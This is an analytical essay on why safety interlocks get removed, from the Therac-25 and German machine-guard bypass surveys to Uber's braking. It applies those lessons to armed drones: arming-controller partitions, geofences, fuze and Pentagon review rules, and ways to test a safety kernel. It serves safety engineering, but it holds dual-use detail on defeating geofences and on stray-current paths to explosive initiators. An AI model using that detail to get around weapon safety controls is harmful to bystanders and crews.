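The Therac-25 was a radiotherapy machine from Atomic Energy of Canada Limited. It treated patients with either an electron beam or X-rays, which it made by firing a much stronger electron beam at a metal target. If the strong beam came on without the target in place, the patient could receive a massive overdose. The previous model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks to prevent this. The manufacturer left many of them out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead.

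Between June 1985 and January 1987, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave six patients massive overdoses, and at least three died from them. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner published the standard investigation in 1993. At a clinic in Tyler, Texas, an operator corrected the treatment type so quickly that part of the software did not register the change. In Yakima, Washington, the software skipped a check on the position of the turntable that held the target whenever a one-byte counter rolled over to zero, which happened on every 256th pass. An ordinary programming error therefore caused the check to fail Anderson's "always invoked" condition.

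The Therac-20 contained the same software fault as the Therac-25 in Tyler, Texas. At a university in Chicago, students' unusual entries on a Therac-20 sometimes blew its fuses, but the interlocks prevented any overdose and so hid the fault. The manufacturer could then regard the code as proven, although the machine's safety record depended on both the code and the interlocks. Developers can likewise overestimate the safety of guidance software that has learned to rely on a safety filter.

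The manufacturer's 1983 safety analysis of the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine left out software errors, whereas fuze engineers assume that software will fail. Nuisance trips also contributed to the accidents. The machine often paused and showed an unexplained error number, sometimes dozens of times a day. After many of these errors, the operator could resume treatment by pressing a single key. In Tyler, Texas, the operator did this after one such message and gave the patient a second overdose. After the accidents, the manufacturer added independent hardware protection.

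### How often workers defeat machine guards

Factory surveys give some idea of how common such removals are, which accidents cannot show. Many machines have a guard with an interlock, a switch that stops the machine when someone opens the guard. Workers can defeat some of these switches with a spare actuator, the key-like part normally fixed to the guard. *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006), a survey of German metalworking firms for the accident insurers, estimated that just under 37% of protective devices were permanently or temporarily out of action.

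This figure averages the answers of 940 people to a questionnaire that explicitly asked for their opinion. The questionnaire came from the DGUV, the umbrella association of the German accident insurers. Inspectors or safety specialists gave about 65% of the answers, and the specialists' estimate was lower, at just under a third. People often repeat the figure as if inspectors had counted the devices. KANBrief's *Machine safety* (2012), for example, says that the study "has shown" it.

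A second part of the survey covered 202 cases in which an inspector had found a defeated device or an employee had pointed one out. The full report from DGUV gives several results that bear on drones:

- Defeating a device took about 12 minutes on average, and three quarters of the cases needed no special tool or key.
- For about 30% to 40% of the machines with devices defeated for automatic operation or setting up, there was no safe way to do the work without defeating them.
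- When workers defeated a device for one task, they left it that way during automatic operation in more than two thirds of cases.
- In 19 cases the manufacturer's own service staff had shown them how to do it.

The inspectors probably found more missing switches than altered software, so the survey may understate changes of the kind most relevant to drones.

Workers accepted these risks although they would be the ones to get hurt. On a scale from 1 to 6, operators rated the danger from defeated devices at 2.5 on average, while inspectors and safety specialists rated it at 4.2. The operators probably came to believe it was safe because they worked every day without an accident. In *Playing Dangerously with Fire*, Hofmann (2022) argues that people mostly defeat safety devices because the protective concept does not suit how they operate the machine, so they experience the guard as harassment.

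DGUV's *Aktuelle Zahlen zum Manipulationsgeschehen* reports a follow-up survey, run from 2020 to 2022, of 839 respondents, most of them safety specialists. They estimated that workers defeated safety devices on 27% of machines, including 10% permanently. This figure is not directly comparable with the earlier one, because the first survey asked about devices in metalworking and the second asked about machines in many industries. It may still reflect an improvement, and 57% of respondents believed that the problem had shrunk over ten years.

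About half of the respondents in the second survey knew of a case in which a supervisor was aware that a device had been defeated. Respondents estimated that 33% of machines had defeated devices in firms that tolerated the practice, compared with 23% in other firms. Accidents from defeated devices had occurred in 37% of the tolerant firms and 18% of the others. These are correlations in a voluntary survey, but they suggest that a commander's attitude toward defeating safety devices could matter as much as the design of a drone's circuit board.

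### Assessing the incentive to defeat a geofence

Under ISO 14119, the international standard for interlocks on machine guards, designers consider why someone would want to defeat an interlock. In the standard's example method, the designer lists every task on a machine, from normal production to cleaning and repair. The designer then notes whether a worker can do each task with the interlock active, and whether defeating the interlock would make the task faster, easier or more precise, or give a better view. If a task is impossible with the interlock active, the incentive to defeat it is high. The designer should first remove the incentive, for example by adding a safe mode for that task. If some incentive remains, the designer has to make the interlock harder to defeat.

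The same method works for a drone's geofence. The table assumes a geofence that relies on satellite navigation and ends the flight when the signal fails.

| Task | Possible with the geofence active? | Gain from defeating it | Incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight well inside the area, no jamming | Yes | None | None |
| Motor test indoors | No, unless there is a test mode | The test becomes possible | High |
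| Move to a new sector at short notice | After loading a new boundary | Time | Moderate |
| Flight close to the boundary | Yes, outside the safety buffer | More usable area | Moderate |
| Flight in a jammed area | Often not | The mission can continue | High |

A test mode that works only with the payload disconnected would remove the incentive in the second row. Without one, a technician may switch the geofence off for a motor test and forget to switch it back on, as often happened with the factory guards. A quicker way to load an authorised boundary would help in the third row, and a buffer that shrinks at low speed in the fourth. For jamming, a second source of position or a timed allowance can reduce the incentive but will not remove it.

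The older European standard that the German researchers used defined easy defeat as defeat by hand or with a readily available object, such as a screw or a coin. For a drone, the equivalent is a laptop with free ground-station software. If someone can change a geofence's boundary with that, the geofence is easy to defeat, even if it runs on a separate chip.

### Comparing the cases

| Case | Nuisance trips | Who could remove the protection | Who bore the harm | Who reviewed the design or change |
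|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto GCAS | Rare by design | The pilot, by overriding it | Mainly the pilot | Air Force, NASA and Lockheed Martin test teams |
| X-62A | No public rate | The test team | The pilots on board and in the other aircraft | The military test organisation |
| Uber in Tempe | A concern for Uber's own braking | Uber, with Volvo's help | A pedestrian | Mainly Uber itself |
| Therac-25 | Frequent pauses | The manufacturer | Patients | Mainly the manufacturer |
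| Machine guards | Frequent obstruction of work | Workers and service staff | Mainly workers | Often nobody |

Collaborative combat aircraft are missing from the table because the public flight results concern interchangeable software rather than any particular safety limit.

Companies removed some of these safety systems for reasons other than nuisance trips. Uber and Volvo switched off the factory braking because two systems interfered with each other, and the Therac-25's manufacturer left out the interlocks because it trusted software. A drone company could remove a termination controller for either reason, even if the controller had never wrongly stopped a flight.

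People also look after a safety system better if it protects them, but the factory workers show that this is not enough. Users must also believe in the danger and be able to do their work with the system in place. An arming controller protects the crew from a danger they understand and interferes little after launch. A geofence on an attack drone mostly protects other people and stops missions that the crew wants to complete. If the comparison holds, arming controllers are more likely than geofences to stay in use in wartime.

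In the Uber and Therac-25 cases, the organisation that gained from the change also largely reviewed it. The two military projects had established test organisations, but they also had far more money and time per aircraft than the maker of a small drone has. The five cases differ in too many ways to show which factor mattered most.

Accident reports are not a fair sample of what happens when companies remove safety systems. If 100 companies remove a safety system and two have fatal accidents as a result, investigators write two detailed reports and the other 98 removals go unrecorded. A reader of those reports would overestimate how often a removal leads to a death and underestimate how often companies remove safety systems. Other developers may have switched off the factory automatic braking in their test cars without harm, and some may have replaced it with something better.

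The reported successes are selective in a different way, because the Air Force and its contractors publish the number of pilots saved and the flights that went well but have less reason to publicise a safety system they dropped. The German surveys avoid some of this selection bias because they did not start from accidents. They suggest that people defeat safety devices far more often than accident reports indicate, but they rely on estimates. No comparable survey of drone crews appears to be public.

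## Reviews, update rules and tests that protect the partition

A company that keeps its arming logic on a separate device pays for an extra board and adds a few grams to the drone. Whether that is worthwhile depends largely on how the rules define a change. The company benefits if outside reviewers don't re-examine guidance updates as long as the device stays the same, but it loses that benefit if they review every code change as if it were a new drone.

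### Army safety releases and the fuze board

Before American soldiers try out a drone that the Army has not formally adopted, the Army Test and Evaluation Command gives their unit a safety release, which lists the hazards, the measures against them and the remaining risk. Each release used to cover only one unit at one place and expire on a set date. The command can now issue a release with a later expiry date or none at all, provided the system's hardware and software do not change (Sumpter, 2025, *ATEC streamlining Safety Release process to accelerate evaluation*).

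Read literally, this condition counts a new object detector on the companion computer as a change, even if the detector cannot reach the payload. A maker that updates its guidance every two weeks would need 26 amended releases a year, with or without a partition. But Sumpter also writes that the command amends a release if "changes impacting safety" have occurred, which might exempt harmless updates. She does not explain who decides whether a change affects safety.

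The command writes releases for payloads as well as for drones. If an arming device had its own release, a guidance update would presumably affect only the drone's release and leave the device's valid. Makers of unarmed commercial drones have an easier route, because the command has published group releases that cover many approved small models at once but exclude armed drones.

The Army Fuze Safety Review Board's criterion for review suits a partition better. The board reviews new fuze designs and, as Barth reports, any modifications "which affect fuze safety", including those on unmanned munitions. Suppose a drone maker issues 20 software updates a year, three of which change the position estimator. If the arming controller has its own sensors and accepts only a request to arm, the board has no reason to review any of them. If the arming controller relies on the drone's estimated position,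 the three changes to the estimator affect fuze safety. If arming and guidance share one firmware image, the maker has to show for each of the 20 updates that nothing affecting fuze safety changed.

Modifying an approved fuze may take a year, so the delay from even three such changes could leave a drone helpless against a new jammer. This gives makers a strong commercial reason to keep arming separate from guidance and perception software. The weak point is that the maker is presumably the first to judge whether a modification affects fuze safety. The board is independent, with seven voting members from different Army commands, but it can review only the modifications sent to it.

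### Directive 3000.09 after a software change

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, covers the whole weapon, including the software that finds and follows targets. Once a weapon has passed its initial operational tests, any further changes must be tested to ensure that "critical safety features have not been degraded." Testers should use automated tools such as simulation where they can, and look for new operating states. The Pentagon's director of operational testing can order extra tests of each new state. If an update changes how the weapon moves between states, the whole system may need another operational test.

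A partition can greatly reduce the amount of testing needed. Suppose a drone has ten flight modes and its arming logic has four states. If both are in one program, testers may have to consider 40 combinations, and an eleventh flight mode adds four more. If the arming controller is separate and never reads the flight mode, they can test its four states once and the new mode by itself. They would still have to test separate parts together where their effects interact, such as when a termination controller cuts the motors of an armed drone.

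The directive doesn't require a separate processor, but it does require tests to confirm that the autonomy algorithms "can be rapidly reprogrammed on new input data". The fuze rules in JOTP-051 ban reprogramming the arming logic, so a drone that has to meet both requirements needs a partition of some kind. The directive also requires a weapon to complete its attack within a time and area that match the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must break off or ask the operator. A kernel with a clock and reliable position data could enforce much of this requirement.

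Some updates also need approval from three senior officials, before formal development and again before fielding. A drone with terminal guidance is semi-autonomous and does not need this approval as long as the operator selects the target. If an update lets the perception model select targets, the drone becomes an autonomous weapon and generally needs the approval. The exceptions are mostly for defending bases, vehicles and vessels. A drone that was already approved needs a new approval if changes to its algorithms, targets or expected countermeasures take it outside the original scope. The deputy secretary can waive the senior review in urgent cases, but the waiver does not cover the tests after a software change.

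The table applies the wording of the three sets of rules to some typical updates. Reviewers might decide individual cases differently.

| Update | Army safety release | Fuze board | Senior review under 3000.09 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New detector, operator still selects the target | Amendment, on a literal reading | Not if arming is separate | No |
| Software begins to select targets | Amendment | Not necessarily | Yes, with some defensive exceptions |
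| New position estimator that also feeds the arming controller | Amendment | Yes | Not for this reason alone |
| New cable from companion computer to payload | Amendment | Yes, if it can affect arming | Not for this reason alone |

The second row is the most worrying, because the fuze board could correctly find nothing to review when an update takes the choice of target away from a person. Only the directive addresses that change, and it is under revision. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that. One of the memorandum's aims was to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", as quoted in a press release from the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego. A week after the memorandum, Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask how he would limit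 the risks if the revised directive compressed testing.

The rules described here are those of January 2023. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as pending in late July, and it isn't clear whether the Pentagon met the 3 September deadline. Congress may write some of the rules into law. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes a defence bill that would do this for some of the testing rules and require the Pentagon to report incidents with autonomous weapons.

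### Ukraine and civil Europe

Ukraine's Ministry of Defence approves drones for service by model, against technical specifications agreed with the maker. Public descriptions of this procedure mostly concern new models and do not make clear which software updates need fresh approval. If the specifications fix the arming conditions but leave the guidance open, they encourage a partition, as the American fuze review does. If nobody reviews updates, a partition saves the maker no paperwork and has to be justified by fewer accidents, which is harder to demonstrate to a brigade that wants more range.

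European civil aviation offers a clearer reward. For riskier flights, operators assess the danger with a method called SORA (Specific Operations Risk Assessment). The edition that Europe adopted in 2019 set three conditions for flights next to much more crowded or sensitive areas:

- The drone leaves its planned flight volume less than once in 10,000 flight hours.
- No single failure takes it beyond the safety buffer around that volume.
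- Any software whose errors could directly take it beyond the buffer meets a development standard that the authority accepts.

Under the last condition, the autopilot has to meet the standard if one error in it can send the drone past the buffer. An independent termination system can remove that requirement by bringing the drone down inside the buffer, either in a crash or under a parachute. The strict standard then applies to the termination system, which can be a small circuit with little or no software, and the operator can keep using a cheap commercial autopilot and update it freely. A later edition of SORA grades containment as low, medium or high.

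The value of this concession depends on how carefully the authority checks independence. On the Swiss Post drones, for example, the parachute's trigger depended on the flight controller. These rules do not cover armed drones, because European aviation safety law excludes military aircraft. An army could still adopt the principle, but it would have to add a condition about where an armed payload may come down.

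### Pressure to approve faster

In May 2026, CBS News' *Pentagon rush to counter drone threat may be undermining safety standards* disclosed an Army memo about an accident at Fort Polk in Louisiana. A small explosive charge on a drone went off indoors as a Special Forces soldier tried to disconnect it. He suffered cuts and a concussion and soon returned to duty. The explosive safety specialist who wrote the memo warned that the Pentagon was in such a hurry over drones that "basic explosive safety principles are being ignored." A colonel at the Army's special operations command confirmed the memo was authentic but said the specialist's comments appeared to be opinion and not based in fact.

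The colonel has a point that a single accident cannot establish a claim about the whole Pentagon. But the reply does not address the training device that set off the charge, which imitates battlefield explosions. The device also lacked the Army's full material release, the formal finding that equipment is safe for use under approved conditions. The Army's central safety office told CBS News that it had received no request to investigate. The office takes only cases involving death, permanent injury or enough financial damage, so many minor accidents that could reveal a pattern probably never reach it.

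Army engineers argue that speed and safety are compatible if designers address safety early. ExecutiveGov quotes Colonel Cuthbertson of the Army's close combat systems office as saying that "bolting safety on at the end of the engineering process" does not work at the speed the Army now wants. He and his colleagues promote common interfaces such as CLIK partly for this reason. The argument is sound for a partition, because an arming controller is much easier to isolate before the circuit board is designed. However, a common interface does not stop a hurried crew from mishandling a live charge, and the Fort Polk accident happened during troubleshooting.

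Hegseth's memo of 28 September 2026 forbids the services to repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. The rule covers only counter-drone systems, some of which are themselves drones. Its wording favours a partition more than the Army's condition for safety releases does, because a maker can argue that new guidance software creates no new risk if the kernel is unchanged. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*, adds that a joint task force will keep a shared store of hazard assessments and approved safety measures. A well-tested arming device might then count towards the approval of several weapons.

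The same memo puts a greater burden on an official who refuses. Any rejection needs a signed explanation. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the corrected version of 5 November requires officials to record each delay or denial as a "risk of inaction". Delay does carry a risk when hostile drones are flying over a base. But a refusal now immediately leaves a record with a name on it, while a mistaken approval may come to light only after an accident. Nuisance trips put similar pressure on developers.

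### Replacing the mission software with the worst version

Reviewers who want to exempt mission software from review need evidence that the partition works. The most direct test replaces the mission software with a program that tries to break the limits. It could fly at full speed towards the boundary, request arming thousands of times, report a false position with high confidence, try to rewrite the kernel's parameters and flood the data link while the kernel is working. Engineers would start on a bench with simulated sensors and then fly the drone with an inert payload over empty ground.

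The test program has to send commands designed to drive the drone out of its permitted area. Random velocity commands rarely hold the drone at full speed towards the boundary for long enough to expose a late switch. Engineers should also run the same commands in simulation without the kernel, because if the drone stays inside the area anyway, the test can't show whether the kernel works.

This test can reveal open parameters, missing checks and safety margins that are too short for the drone's real top speed. If 3,000 varied attacks all fail, the success rate of attacks of that kind is probably below 0.1%, at 95% confidence. The test does not cover attacks the testers didn't think of, a damaged propeller, or a port that somebody opens in the next release. Because the number of tries is finite, it can also miss a single unsafe action that the kernel would admit.

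Parts of the test have been public for years, in the HACMS attack on a helicopter, NASA's simulated failure with Safeguard, and Nesti and colleagues' simulated attack on a rover. A maker of small attack drones could run a modest version in a week or two. A buyer could ask for the test program as well as the results, to repeat the test after an update.

### Comparing releases and tracing wires

Another test is to compare the kernel's code and parameters before and after every release. A computer can reduce both to a short digest, and any difference in the digest shows a change. This would catch a main firmware release that quietly replaces the program on a coprocessor, as ArduPilot's releases can, or a threshold adjustment that the builder left out of the release notes.

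Engineers should compare each release with both the previous release and the version that reviewers approved. In the earlier model of rising thresholds, each step looked moderate, and only a comparison with the original would have shown the whole shift. Engineers should also read the code and settings from the chip itself, because the build server holds only what the maker meant to install. If the main processor relays the reading, faulty or hostile firmware could return an old copy, so the kernel's chip should sign a digest of its own code and settings.

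A limit may no longer be valid even if its digest is identical, since the drone or its source of position may have changed. Anyone can make part of this comparison for ArduPilot and PX4, whose source code and revision history are public, but outsiders cannot do so for most commercial and military drones.

Such a comparison also helps with a rule the Pentagon introduced on 8 September 2026. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that a human must review and approve any AI-generated change to safety-critical functions. A partition keeps the list of files that need this review short. The list becomes very long in a single firmware image, where even a camera driver is arguably safety-critical if it can block the geofence check.

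Comparing software does not reveal a new cable. To find one, an engineer has to trace every electrical path from each battery, processor pin and connector to the motors and the payload. These paths can include a carbon-fibre frame, which conducts electricity but does not appear as a wire on circuit diagrams. The Fort Polk memo raises this possibility. Its author suspected static electricity or radio energy, possibly because a loose relay had let current flow through the drone's carbon-fibre frame.

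Suppose an electrical initiator has a resistance of 1 ohm and is guaranteed not to fire below 1 ampere. With a 16-volt battery, any stray path of up to 15 ohms could deliver that current. Engineers can look for such paths by replacing the initiator with a harmless resistor and measuring the current while they restart each processor, transmit on each radio and shake the frame. They need to repeat this test after repairs, hard landings and design changes.

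Tracing finds forgotten connectors, shared power supplies and outputs that avoid the kernel, such as the AUX outputs on a Pixhawk. It is weaker against static and radio energy, which can reach an initiator without a complete wire. A single data cable can also carry both harmless and dangerous messages, and only the software test can tell those apart. Public Pixhawk documentation makes much of the tracing possible on paper, but each builder adds wiring that no manufacturer's diagram includes.

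### Logging trips and close calls

The tests so far examine a drone before it flies. Logs of real flights can show whether the mission software has begun to rely on the kernel. For each flight, the kernel would record how often it intervened, how many commands it rejected and how close the drone came to the limit. Suppose the drone never crosses the boundary with either the old or the new version of the guidance software, but its typical closest approach shrinks from 80 metres to 15. The new version leaves much less room for an error in the kernel.

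Small samples can mislead. If the old version had three nuisance trips in 100 flights and the new one has six, chance could easily explain the difference. With 30 and 60 trips in 1,000 flights each, it almost certainly does not. A sudden drop to zero also deserves an inspection, because a disconnected kernel would produce the same result.

Most attack drones do not come back, so engineers get their log data only if it arrives by radio. This leaves a serious gap, because flights under heavy jamming put the most strain on a geofence and are also the most likely to be missing from the log. A kernel could send a very short summary before the link fails, or engineers could rely on training flights and accept that these put less strain on the geofence.

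The Pentagon already asks for monitoring, but some projects seem unready to do it. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) says the Government Accountability Office surveyed officials on ten military AI projects, including weapons. Officials on three of the projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. This is a warning sign, but some of the projects were at an early stage, and ten out of more than 300 is too small a sample to show how common the problem is.

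The best published drone example is NASA's series of flights in which the safety system only recorded its decisions. A drone maker could test each new release the same way and count the nuisance trips before they can end a mission early.

### A signing key outside the product team

A log helps only if someone can act on it, and the product team has the strongest motive to loosen the limit. The builder can therefore give the kernel's separate signing key to someone outside that team, such as a safety office, the buyer or an independent laboratory. An easy test is to have the product team try to install a kernel with a shorter safety margin, which the drone should refuse.

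Each request for a signature leaves a record, but it also delays urgent corrections to the kernel. The builder can reduce the delay by giving keys to three people and requiring any two to sign, so that no single person can loosen the limit. If each person has a 90% chance of being available on a given day, independently of the others, at least two are available on about 97% of days.

A separate signing key doesn't protect against a bypass cable or an unsigned boundary file, or against a key holder who signs whatever arrives. Key holders may well do that if their refusals count as a risk of inaction and they never hear about close calls. They therefore need the logs, the test results, and an employer that doesn't lose money when a release is late. Drone makers seldom publish who holds their keys, so a buyer would have to ask.
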